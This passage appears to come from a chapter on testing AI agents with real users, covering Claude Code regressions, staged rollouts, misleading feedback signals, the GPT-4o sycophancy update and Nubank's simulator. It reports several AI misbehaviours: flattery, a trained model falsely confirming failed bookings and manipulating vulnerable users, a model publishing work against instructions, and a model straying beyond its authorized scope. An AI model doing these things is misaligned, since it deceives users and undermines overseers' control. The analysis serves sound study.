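The second change was meant to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also temporarily stores recently processed text in a cache, which reduces the computation needed for the next message, but the text drops out of the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once so that it had less text to reprocess. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing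 with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their usage allowances unusually fast.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Many employees were using a build meant for testing new features, and an unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its code review tool on the faulty change again. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

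The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, but older models received it too. The 3% drop found only in the broader evaluations affected both Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The dates help explain why the causes were so hard to separate. The first two changes were both in effect from March 26 to April 7. After Anthropic restored high effort, the agent was still forgetful for three more days when people returned to idle sessions, so they could reasonably have concluded that the fix hadn't worked. The length limit arrived six days after the bug was gone, on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed worse code could have blamed the new model.

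Google advises running only one trial at a time because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's results. A company that makes several changes a week may find that too slow. It could instead assign users to each change by a separate random draw, so that people with and without one change are equally likely to have the other. The company can then measure the average effect of each change, but it still has to check how the changes work together. Anthropic says, for example, that the length limit hurt the agent's code when combined with other prompt changes.

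A fault that badly affects a few sessions can also be hard to detect in an average. Suppose 10% of sessions resume after a long break, and a bug cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only two points, and detecting that drop takes 6,400 sessions per version. If someone thinks to check resumed sessions separately, fewer than 100 per version would be enough, and a random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain that many.

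Users supplied such clues. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people on X, GitHub and Reddit exchanging benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had become quicker to start editing, did less research first and reasoned less deeply. These symptoms are consistent with Anthropic's explanation, though it doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

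Anthropic says users' reports made the repairs possible, but it was slow to convince people that it was listening. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first attributed the problems to deliberate changes listed in its public changelog. Some users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes.

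Anthropic then changed how it releases updates:

- More employees will use the exact public build.
- The code review tool will see more of the related code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will have a gradual release and a soak period, a set time in limited use before it goes further.

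The broader evaluations would very likely have caught the length limit. Wider use of the public build might still have missed the reasoning bug, since another change was hiding it there too. A gradual release would help most with the lowered effort, if Anthropic chose the early group at random. With a random group on medium effort and everyone else on high, the company could have compared complaint rates in the two groups over the same days, and ordinary variation would have affected both alike.

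### Whether companies should learn from live use

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so companies have to combine testing with limited, monitored use. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its browser pilot, arguing that internal tests can't reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit or how attackers will approach them. The Claude Code episode partly supports this view. Only users could show that they preferred slower, better work, but an available test would have revealed the fault in the length limit, which gave customers worse code for four days.

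Critics object that the people who bear the risk often haven't chosen it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) regards introducing a new technology as an experiment on society. He cites a European expert group that worried in 2007 about citizens becoming subjects of "experiments which are not called by name". Van de Poel accepts such experiments and favors gradual introduction because prediction has limits, but he sets 16 conditions. The first is that developers use all other reasonable means of learning about the risks beforehand. The release of the length limit didn't meet that condition. Willison's objection to the browser agent goes further, because he thinks the protection has to be completely reliable before any release, even a careful, gradual one.

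Companies can answer that people agreed to take part. This defense works well for the browser pilot, where Anthropic asked for volunteers, described the attacks and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites. But the agent also reads emails from people who never volunteered. Van de Poel doubts that informed consent can justify experiments with new technology, because it's hard to identify everyone affected and nobody can describe risks that are still unknown. He would instead require that people are informed, that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and that participants can influence it and withdraw. A random trial on 1% of customers often meets none of these conditions. Anthropic treated Claude Code's users better when it lowered the effort level, a change it announced in the program and let them reverse, than when it introduced the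 length limit. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked the company to at least tell users when it changes the system prompt. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to work, where consent is also doubtful because employees may be unable to refuse a tool their employer has chosen.

Google's main argument for releasing software in stages is that only a small share of users is exposed to a new version at first. Van de Poel also asks developers to scale up deliberately, an idea he traces to the philosopher Karl Popper's case for social reform in small steps. Limiting exposure reduces the number of people a fault harms, but it doesn't lessen the harm to someone whose emails the agent has deleted. It also conflicts with the need for data. To detect a one-point decline at 1% of traffic, the shop has to let thousands of customers use what may be a worse agent.

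The remaining reply is that a company can pause a release or roll it back. OpenAI did so with its long-running model, and it calls being able to do so an essential part of learning from use. But restoring the old agent doesn't undo what the new one did. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model published work outside the company against its instructions, and other people had built on that work before OpenAI withdrew it. Van de Poel says harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, which made up for some lost allowance but not for time spent repairing bad code.

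Developers can do more to make an agent's actions reversible before a release than after it. The shop could hold the new agent's refunds for a day before paying them, so that if it withdrew the agent, it could also cancel any mistaken refunds still on hold. Customers would wait a little longer for their money during the trial.

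## What user feedback measures and how it misleads

Once customers are using the refund agent, they can give explicit feedback through ratings, surveys, written complaints and interviews. They also give implicit feedback through their behavior, such as keeping the agent's work, interrupting it or leaving. Both kinds depend on the customer as well as the agent, so a developer has to consider other causes before treating feedback as a measure of the agent's quality.

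### What each signal can mean

| Signal | What a developer hopes it shows | What else can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The agent did well or badly | The customer likes or dislikes the refund policy |
| Survey answer | General satisfaction | Politeness, or the wording of the question |
| Written complaint | A fault in the agent | A late parcel, or a fault the customer has read about online |
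| Interview | Why a customer was unhappy | Poor memory, or a wish to please the interviewer |
| Edit kept | Good work | The user didn't check it |
| Repeated request | The first answer failed | The user has had a better idea |
| Interruption | The agent was going wrong | Close supervision, or the user already has enough help |
| Handover to staff | The agent couldn't cope | Sensible caution, or a customer who always prefers a person |
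| Departure | The customer gave up | The agent solved the problem |

Kept edits can also mislead, though they may look like the most objective of these signals. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents, and records which lines the agent wrote and which lines ended up in the project. Users kept 65.0% of what the agent produced when it wrote practically all the code, and 55.9% when people and agent shared the writing. The higher figure could mean that the agent's work was better or that users examined it less. A security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code written almost entirely by agents, which makes the second explanation more likely, though the two groups may also have been working on different kinds of project. The risk of misreading such signals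 grows when a company trains its agent on them, as the coding-tool company Cursor does.

A developer who counted every correction as a failed task would also badly underestimate how often the agent succeeds. The programmers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it). Yet a language model that read the whole sessions scored 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. The most common type of user knew what they wanted and kept correcting details until they got it.

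Whether people abandon a session depends partly on their skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among the sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% and everyone else 5% to 7%. An advertising campaign that brought in many beginners could therefore raise the number of abandoned sessions even if the agent didn't change.

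### Interruptions in Claude Code

A rise in interruptions isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people may interrupt an agent more even as they give it more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%.

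By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse the next step, but those who let it run have to stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, and that many of them watch it closely.

That is probably part of the explanation, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who left. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often when the task is complex. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The interruption rate can therefore fall as an agent improves and rise as users become more skilled.

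Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In 32% of cases the person added technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the code. So about one in seven interruptions came from someone who may have been content. Anthropic's researchers couldn't check Claude's classifications by hand because of the company's privacy rules.

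When the interruption rate changes, a developer should first check whether the mix of users has changed. Suppose new users and experienced users each account for half of all turns. At the rates Anthropic found, the overall interruption rate is 7%. If new users' share rises to three quarters, the rate falls to 6%, and the agent appears to have improved. Such a shift is plausible, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Comparing users with similar experience removes most of the problem. Reading the next message often shows whether the person interrupted to correct the agent or because they had finished with the task.

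### Who bothers to answer

Explicit ratings have a similar problem, called response bias, because the people who rate an agent differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 customers use the refund agent and 80% are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 4% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop receives 80 good ratings and 80 bad ones, so only 50% of the ratings are good.

If *s* is the share of satisfied customers, and dissatisfied customers are *k* times as likely to leave a rating, then

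share of positive ratings = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

With *s* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this gives 50%. The number of customers isn't in the formula, so collecting more ratings doesn't help. A shop with a million customers would receive 16,000 ratings and could calculate a margin of error below one percentage point, but the figure would still be 50%.

Now suppose the shop starts asking for a rating after each completed refund, and satisfied customers become twice as likely to respond.

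| Situation | Satisfied customers | Satisfied who rate | Dissatisfied who rate | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 1% | 4% | 50% |
| New request for ratings | 80% | 2% | 4% | 67% |
| New request, worse agent | 70% | 2% | 4% | 54% |
| No new request, better agent | 85% | 1% | 4% | 59% |

The request alone raises positive ratings by 17 points. This can hide a serious decline, because even if the share of customers the agent satisfies drops by ten points, the shop's ratings still end up higher than they were at first.

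Ratings are more useful when customers' rating habits stay the same. In the last row, the agent has improved and its ratings rise, although they show a gain of almost nine points when the true gain is five. An A/B test that asks both groups for ratings in the same way should therefore usually identify the better version, unless the change being tested affects who responds. For example, a friendlier agent might make mildly annoyed customers reluctant to leave a bad rating. If that halved the response rate among dissatisfied customers, the share of ratings that are positive would rise from 50% to 67% without any more customers being satisfied.

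Records of behavior also leave people out. Baumann and colleagues studied sessions that programmers had agreed to share, which had an average success score of 73.2. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. It would be 51.2 if the missing share were 30%.

Even a grader that reads every transcript can pick up this bias. In Anthropic's study of expertise, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. A user's confirmation that the work was right was one kind of evidence that counted as verification. Anthropic suggests that managers may be better at directing an agent, or just more likely to tell it when they got what they wanted.

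### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests is called sycophancy. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and favorable reactions from users to justify releasing it.

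OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. Each signal has a weight, and together they cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

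An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest response to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest response wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but at 40% the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering response wins whenever ratings make up more than a third of the total, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

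Ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also blamed the system message that launched with the update. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using the feedback.

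The update did well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, where a small number of users tried it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that employees called the winning version HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day. But these tests relied on the same sort of approval that the model had just learned to win, so they were poorly suited to detecting whether it did so in a bad way. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

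Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than the unease of a few experienced people when it decided to release the model.

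The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one user jokingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was unacceptable, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

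Neither the people who complained on social media nor those who gave ratings were a random sample of users, and most users may well have liked the update. The complaints were still better evidence than the ratings, because anyone could read the conversations and see that the advice was bad. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

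The rollback didn't completely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

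On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said imperfect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's later releases include more evidence about behavior. With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI published a new set of alignment evaluations and reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within what users had authorized. Later that month, it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety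 Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

OpenAI has stopped a major launch because of problems with behavior, but it had test results to support that decision. Its promise is harder to keep when a model scores well and users like it, but experienced testers distrust it, as they did HH. The GPT-6.1 decision is only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in that case.

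Commercial pressure also makes that part of the promise harder to keep. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering, and some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Immediate approval and lasting benefit

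A customer who gives a thumbs-up when the agent says a refund is on its way doesn't yet know whether it is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from such ratings. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on good and bad ratings from simulated users.

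In one task, a user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

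In another experiment, most users looking for emotional support rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and the trained models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the harmful behavior. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

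These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they wrote the vulnerable users' gullibility or dependence into descriptions the model could read, while real people give fewer clues. The booking result is harder to dismiss, because even users who aren't gullible may reward a false confirmation if they can't see the tool's result. GPT-4o later provided evidence from a real product that ratings can push a model toward flattery, but not that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

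Frequent use is an equally unreliable sign of benefit. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may have talked to it more. But a company that measured success by how often people came back would have counted the users who were doing worst as its best results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

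### More reliable ways to collect feedback

One remedy is to ask users for feedback later. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. For the refund agent, waiting a week to ask could reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 1,000 customers use each of two versions, 100 payments fail in each group, and 810 of the other 900 customers are satisfied.

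| | Satisfied at once | Satisfied a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Version that admits failed payments | 810 + 20 = 83% | 810 + 70 = 88% |
| Version that claims they succeeded | 810 + 90 = 90% | 810 + 5 = 81.5% |

In this invented example, staff have sorted out most of the payments that the honest version reported, while the other version's customers have discovered that no money arrived. The shop should still ask some questions immediately, because people forget whether the agent was polite or asked for the same number twice. Late surveys also miss customers who have stopped using the shop, and they may have the most to complain about.

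The shop can reduce response bias by choosing customers at random and trying hard to get an answer from each. Suppose it contacts 500 customers and 300 reply, of whom 240, or 80%, are satisfied. The share of all 500 who are satisfied could be anywhere from 48%, if everyone who didn't reply was unhappy, to 88%, if they were all satisfied. If 450 replied and 80% of them were satisfied, the range would narrow to between 72% and 82%. The shop would often learn more by calling people who didn't reply than by sending the survey to thousands more.

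Reviewing a random sample of conversations doesn't require users to reply to anything. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined such a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Before the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI hadn't been searching conversations for signs of distress, so it didn't know how common they were. This method depends on a grader recognizing the problem, and it raises privacy questions that a survey doesn't.

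Expert staff can judge things that customers can't see. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support employees gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases while they worked. For each case, a language model suggested two replies. The employee chose the better one, recorded whether they had used it and why, scored the relevance of the documents it was based on and added any missing information.

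Airbnb had previously relied on people to label old conversations, and updating a model took three months. The new system cut that to weeks. Its labels were also closer to what employees actually did with customers, with agreement on which documents were relevant rising from 44% to 92%. In direct comparisons, people preferred the newly trained model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33%.

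Experts' preferences can still mislead a model. The table compares a model Airbnb trained on replies that employees had clearly preferred with one trained only on the preferred replies they had also used. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Accuracy of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clearly preferred replies | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Preferred replies that staff also used | 0.718 | 0.137 |

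Tuning on preference alone made the replies seem more helpful, but the model cited the wrong documents more often. Filtering by use produced a smaller gain in helpfulness but also improved citation accuracy over the starting point. Employees were probably more careful about a reply they were going to send to a customer than about one they only had to compare with another.

In about 2,000 further cases, Zhao and colleagues compared labels that employees gave during a conversation with labels they gave afterwards. Waiting made little difference to most labels, but agreement about missing information was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards. Even experts can't say whether the customer was happy with the result, so their feedback can't replace customers' own.

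A written standard helps developers decide how to act on user feedback. If a customer complains that the agent refused a refund after 60 days and the policy allows 30, the agent did its job, although many such complaints might be a reason to change the policy. Praise for a refund the agent shouldn't have given shouldn't count in its favor. Developers have to write the standard before the ratings arrive, or they will be tempted to excuse whatever proves popular.

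Critics can reasonably ask why a company's standard should override what its users say they want. Some people missed the warmth of GPT-4o, and OpenAI now lets users choose among several personalities. Letting users choose seems sensible for tone, because people differ and can judge the result for themselves. It works less well for honesty about a failed payment, because the customer rating the conversation doesn't know the payment failed.

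## Two deployments followed from simulation to real users

Nubank's card-support agents hold huge numbers of short conversations. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, to set up an agent that ran one small shop for months. Both projects moved from simulation to real customers, and the published accounts are detailed enough to compare the two stages.

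### Satisfaction and self-service at Nubank

Nubank's first card agent, Card Delivery, helps customers find out where their new card is. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests and is the bank's busiest chat-support agent in Brazil. Nubank judges both by two live measures.

One is the transactional net promoter score, or tNPS. After a conversation, customers rate in a survey how likely they are to recommend the service, usually from 0 to 10. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 6 or less are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to +100.

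The other is the self-service rate, the share of sessions in which the customer completes the case with the agent without asking for a person.

Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its tNPS by giving up some self-service, because Nubank scores agents and staff separately. Suppose 1,000 customers write in, 800 with easy cases and 200 with hard ones. The agent settles 90% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. Among customers with easy cases, 70% are promoters and 10% are detractors. Among those with hard cases, 20% are promoters and 60% are detractors.

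| | Agent keeps every case | Agent passes hard cases to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 60% | 70% |
| Detractors | 20% | 10% |
| tNPS | +40 | +60 |
| Self-service rate | 80% | 72% |

The agent's tNPS rises by 20 points although no customer gets better service. The same effect complicates comparisons with staff. Gupta and colleagues found that Card Management's tNPS was only 1.1 points below that of expert staff, but staff take over the cases the agent can't resolve, so the two scores cover different kinds of cases.

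### How Nubank screens a new version

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how Nubank decides which versions of its agent are worth trying on customers. The bank uses Snowglobe, a simulator from Guardrails AI. Snowglobe takes a description of the agent and its tools, generates simulated customers with different problems and writing styles, and has them talk to the agent. It also simulates the agent's tools. Nubank used 4,000 real conversations to help set up the simulator.

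A round of screening starts with a falsifiable hypothesis, such as that a new prompt will reduce unnecessary handovers to staff. The team decides in advance which result would justify a live test. It then runs the incumbent and then each candidate through the simulator with the same settings, and has the same judges score all the conversations. A candidate that meets the criterion can go to a live A/B test. Otherwise the team revises it and compares it with the same incumbent again. The team uses the live test to settle small or unclear differences.

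Gupta and colleagues started the live test of each Card Delivery version at 1% of traffic and increased the share later.

For Card Management, the team tested a starting version and four revisions. An LLM judge counted how often each one passed a customer to staff without good reason. The starting version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did so more often, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the last did so less often, at 16.0%. The screening therefore kept three apparently worse agents away from customers. It used some computing time, but a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes.

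The evidence for the winning version was weaker than the evidence against two of the losing ones. If Nubank ran 250 conversations per version, as it did when it tested the simulator on Card Delivery, the 6.4-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 6.9 points. The team had also revised the winner's prompt using simulated examples, so that version may have partly adapted to Snowglobe's simulated customers. Both are good reasons to treat a pass only as permission for a live test, which is how Nubank uses it.

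### Simulated and real card customers

Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated Card Delivery conversations with 4,000 real ones. The simulated customers wrote far more than the real ones, which is consistent with the studies of τ-bench.

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Median words from the customer | 19 | 111 |
| Conversations with at most 50 customer words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| Median messages from the customer | 3 | 6 |
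| Conversations with eight or more customer messages | 10.6% | 25.2% |

The last simulated figure would probably have been higher without a limit, because every one of those conversations stopped at exactly eight messages.

Seven Nubank experts also tried to tell 50 real conversations from 50 simulated ones using only the dialogue. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

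A talkative simulated customer can hide an agent's mistake. The agent needs the full address, including details such as an apartment number, to send a replacement card. A simulated customer who writes 111 words may give those details unprompted, in which case an agent that forgets to ask for them will still pass the test. The simulator also can't reveal faults in the bank's own systems, because it never calls them. If the card-ordering service were slow or processed an order twice, Nubank would find out only in other tests or in live use.

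### The live results

Nubank ran live A/B tests of two changes that had passed its screening. One test compared Card Management with Card Delivery. The other kept Card Management but replaced its model, GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download.

| Change | tNPS (95% interval) | Self-service rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management instead of Card Delivery | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) |
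| Qwen3.5 instead of GPT-5.2 | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) |

The 36.69-point gain in tNPS could come from about 18% of respondents moving from detractor to promoter, since each move raises the percentage of promoters and lowers the percentage of detractors. So it doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied. The gain is still very large, and chance can't explain it. The comparison used about 2,000 survey answers, far fewer than the 27,800 sessions used for the self-service figure, so it could be distorted if the new agent changed which customers responded.

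It is less clear how much of the gain came from simulation. Card Management could handle requests that Card Delivery couldn't, and customers prefer an agent that can help them. Wider scope probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because self-service should then have risen much more. But the live test compared two whole agents, not the version that won the screening and the version the team started from, so it can't show whether the screening picked the better version.

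The change of model is a fairer test, because the agent's job stayed the same. The team had tried 29 configurations of several open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Qwen3.5 left fewer conversations incomplete than GPT-5.2 (22.6% against 37.6%), but it failed the check on retrieving information about the customer's case 35.2% of the time, against 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team found this problem before any customer encountered it and reduced the failures by rewriting the prompt. In the live test, the agent then settled more cases on its own, while satisfaction hardly changed. It would be hard to get this result by handing off difficult cases, because that would have pushed the two measures in opposite directions.

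Self-service can also rise because customers give up before asking for a person. Stable tNPS is evidence against that here, though people who give up may not answer surveys. Counting how many customers come back within a week about the same card would show whether this happened.

### How well the simulator predicts

Alcobaça and colleagues report a high correlation between simulated and live scores. Five LLM judges graded real and simulated conversations with each of four Card Delivery versions that Nubank had already released, and the researchers averaged the failure rates across judges. For comparison, they built a plain simulator by instructing GPT-5.6 Sol to act as a customer.

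| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Plain simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe's scores have a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones and put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order. But with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 26% of the time, and a random order would get five or more pairs right one time in six.

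The sizes of the differences measured in Snowglobe are also unreliable. From version 1 to version 2, the failure rate rose by about three points with real customers and by more than 22 in Snowglobe. From version 1 to version 3, it fell by 4.5 points with real customers but rose slightly in Snowglobe, so a team relying on the simulator would have rejected a real improvement.

These results are also judges' scores, not tNPS or self-service. The same judges graded both sets of conversations, so a consistent mistake, such as failing long answers, could make the two sets look more alike. The strongest result is the comparison with the plain simulator, where version 4 scored worst even though it was the best. Snowglobe's extra structure seems to have helped, at least for this agent.

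In June, Gupta and colleagues had compared a baseline and ten later versions of Card Delivery, and found that versions with fewer failures in offline evaluation also had higher tNPS and self-service in live use. The two versions with the largest offline improvements, 20 to 25 points, gained about 37 points of tNPS, while a version with almost no offline improvement gained almost no tNPS.

This compares offline scores with what customers reported, and it covers more versions. But the baseline could only search help articles and transfer people to staff. Later versions could look up a delivery and send a new card, and those abilities would improve the judges' scores and please customers even if the judges couldn't detect subtle differences. The correlation therefore shows that offline evaluation can detect a much more capable agent, but it provides little evidence about whether offline evaluation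 could identify the better of two wordings of the same prompt.

Nubank had also excluded versions with low offline scores before they reached customers, so nobody knows how those would have done. Some may have been better than their scores suggested. The bank could find out by occasionally giving 1% of customers a version that narrowly fails the screening, provided its faults are harmless, like wordiness.

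Alcobaça and colleagues also report that simulation made development 4.8 times faster. Card Delivery went through ten versions in 212 days, or 21.2 days each, and Card Management went through five in 22 days, or 4.4 days each. But Card Management was a different project, and its team started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools and with judges that Nubank had already calibrated. The Card Delivery versions also went to live customers, which takes time, while most of the Card Management versions failed in simulation. Simulation very likely saved time, since its main purpose is to reject versions quickly, but the 4.8 figure doesn't reliably measure how much.

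Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the rest work for Nubank, so all of them have some interest in a good result. They still reported the large differences in length and that the experts succeeded in spotting simulated conversations. A repeat of the comparison by an independent group on another company's agent would be more informative than further results from Nubank.

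### A simulated vending machine

Most Nubank customers write only a few messages, and a mistake with one customer rarely affects the next. In a shop, the effects of a bad decision last longer, since an agent that spends its money on the wrong stock in March has less to spend in April.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on a simulated business of this kind before anyone gave a model a real shop to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds products with a search engine, emails wholesalers, sets prices and sends a second agent to restock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which can cover more than 200 simulated days.

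GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. The customers never write at all. A formula decides what they buy:

daily sales ≈ usual sales × effect of price × effect of day, season and weather × effect of variety

The program adds some random variation and limits sales to what the machine holds. Customers buy less when prices are high, but none can ask for a discount.

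Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. It assumed a delivery had arrived on the morning of the expected date, failed to restock the machine, and concluded the business had collapsed. It declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee continued, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

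Other models derailed after the same small misunderstanding, which they could have cleared up by checking the stock again later. Limited memory didn't seem to be the cause. Models often kept selling for weeks after their memory was full, and when Backlund and Petersson gave one model more memory, it did worse.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

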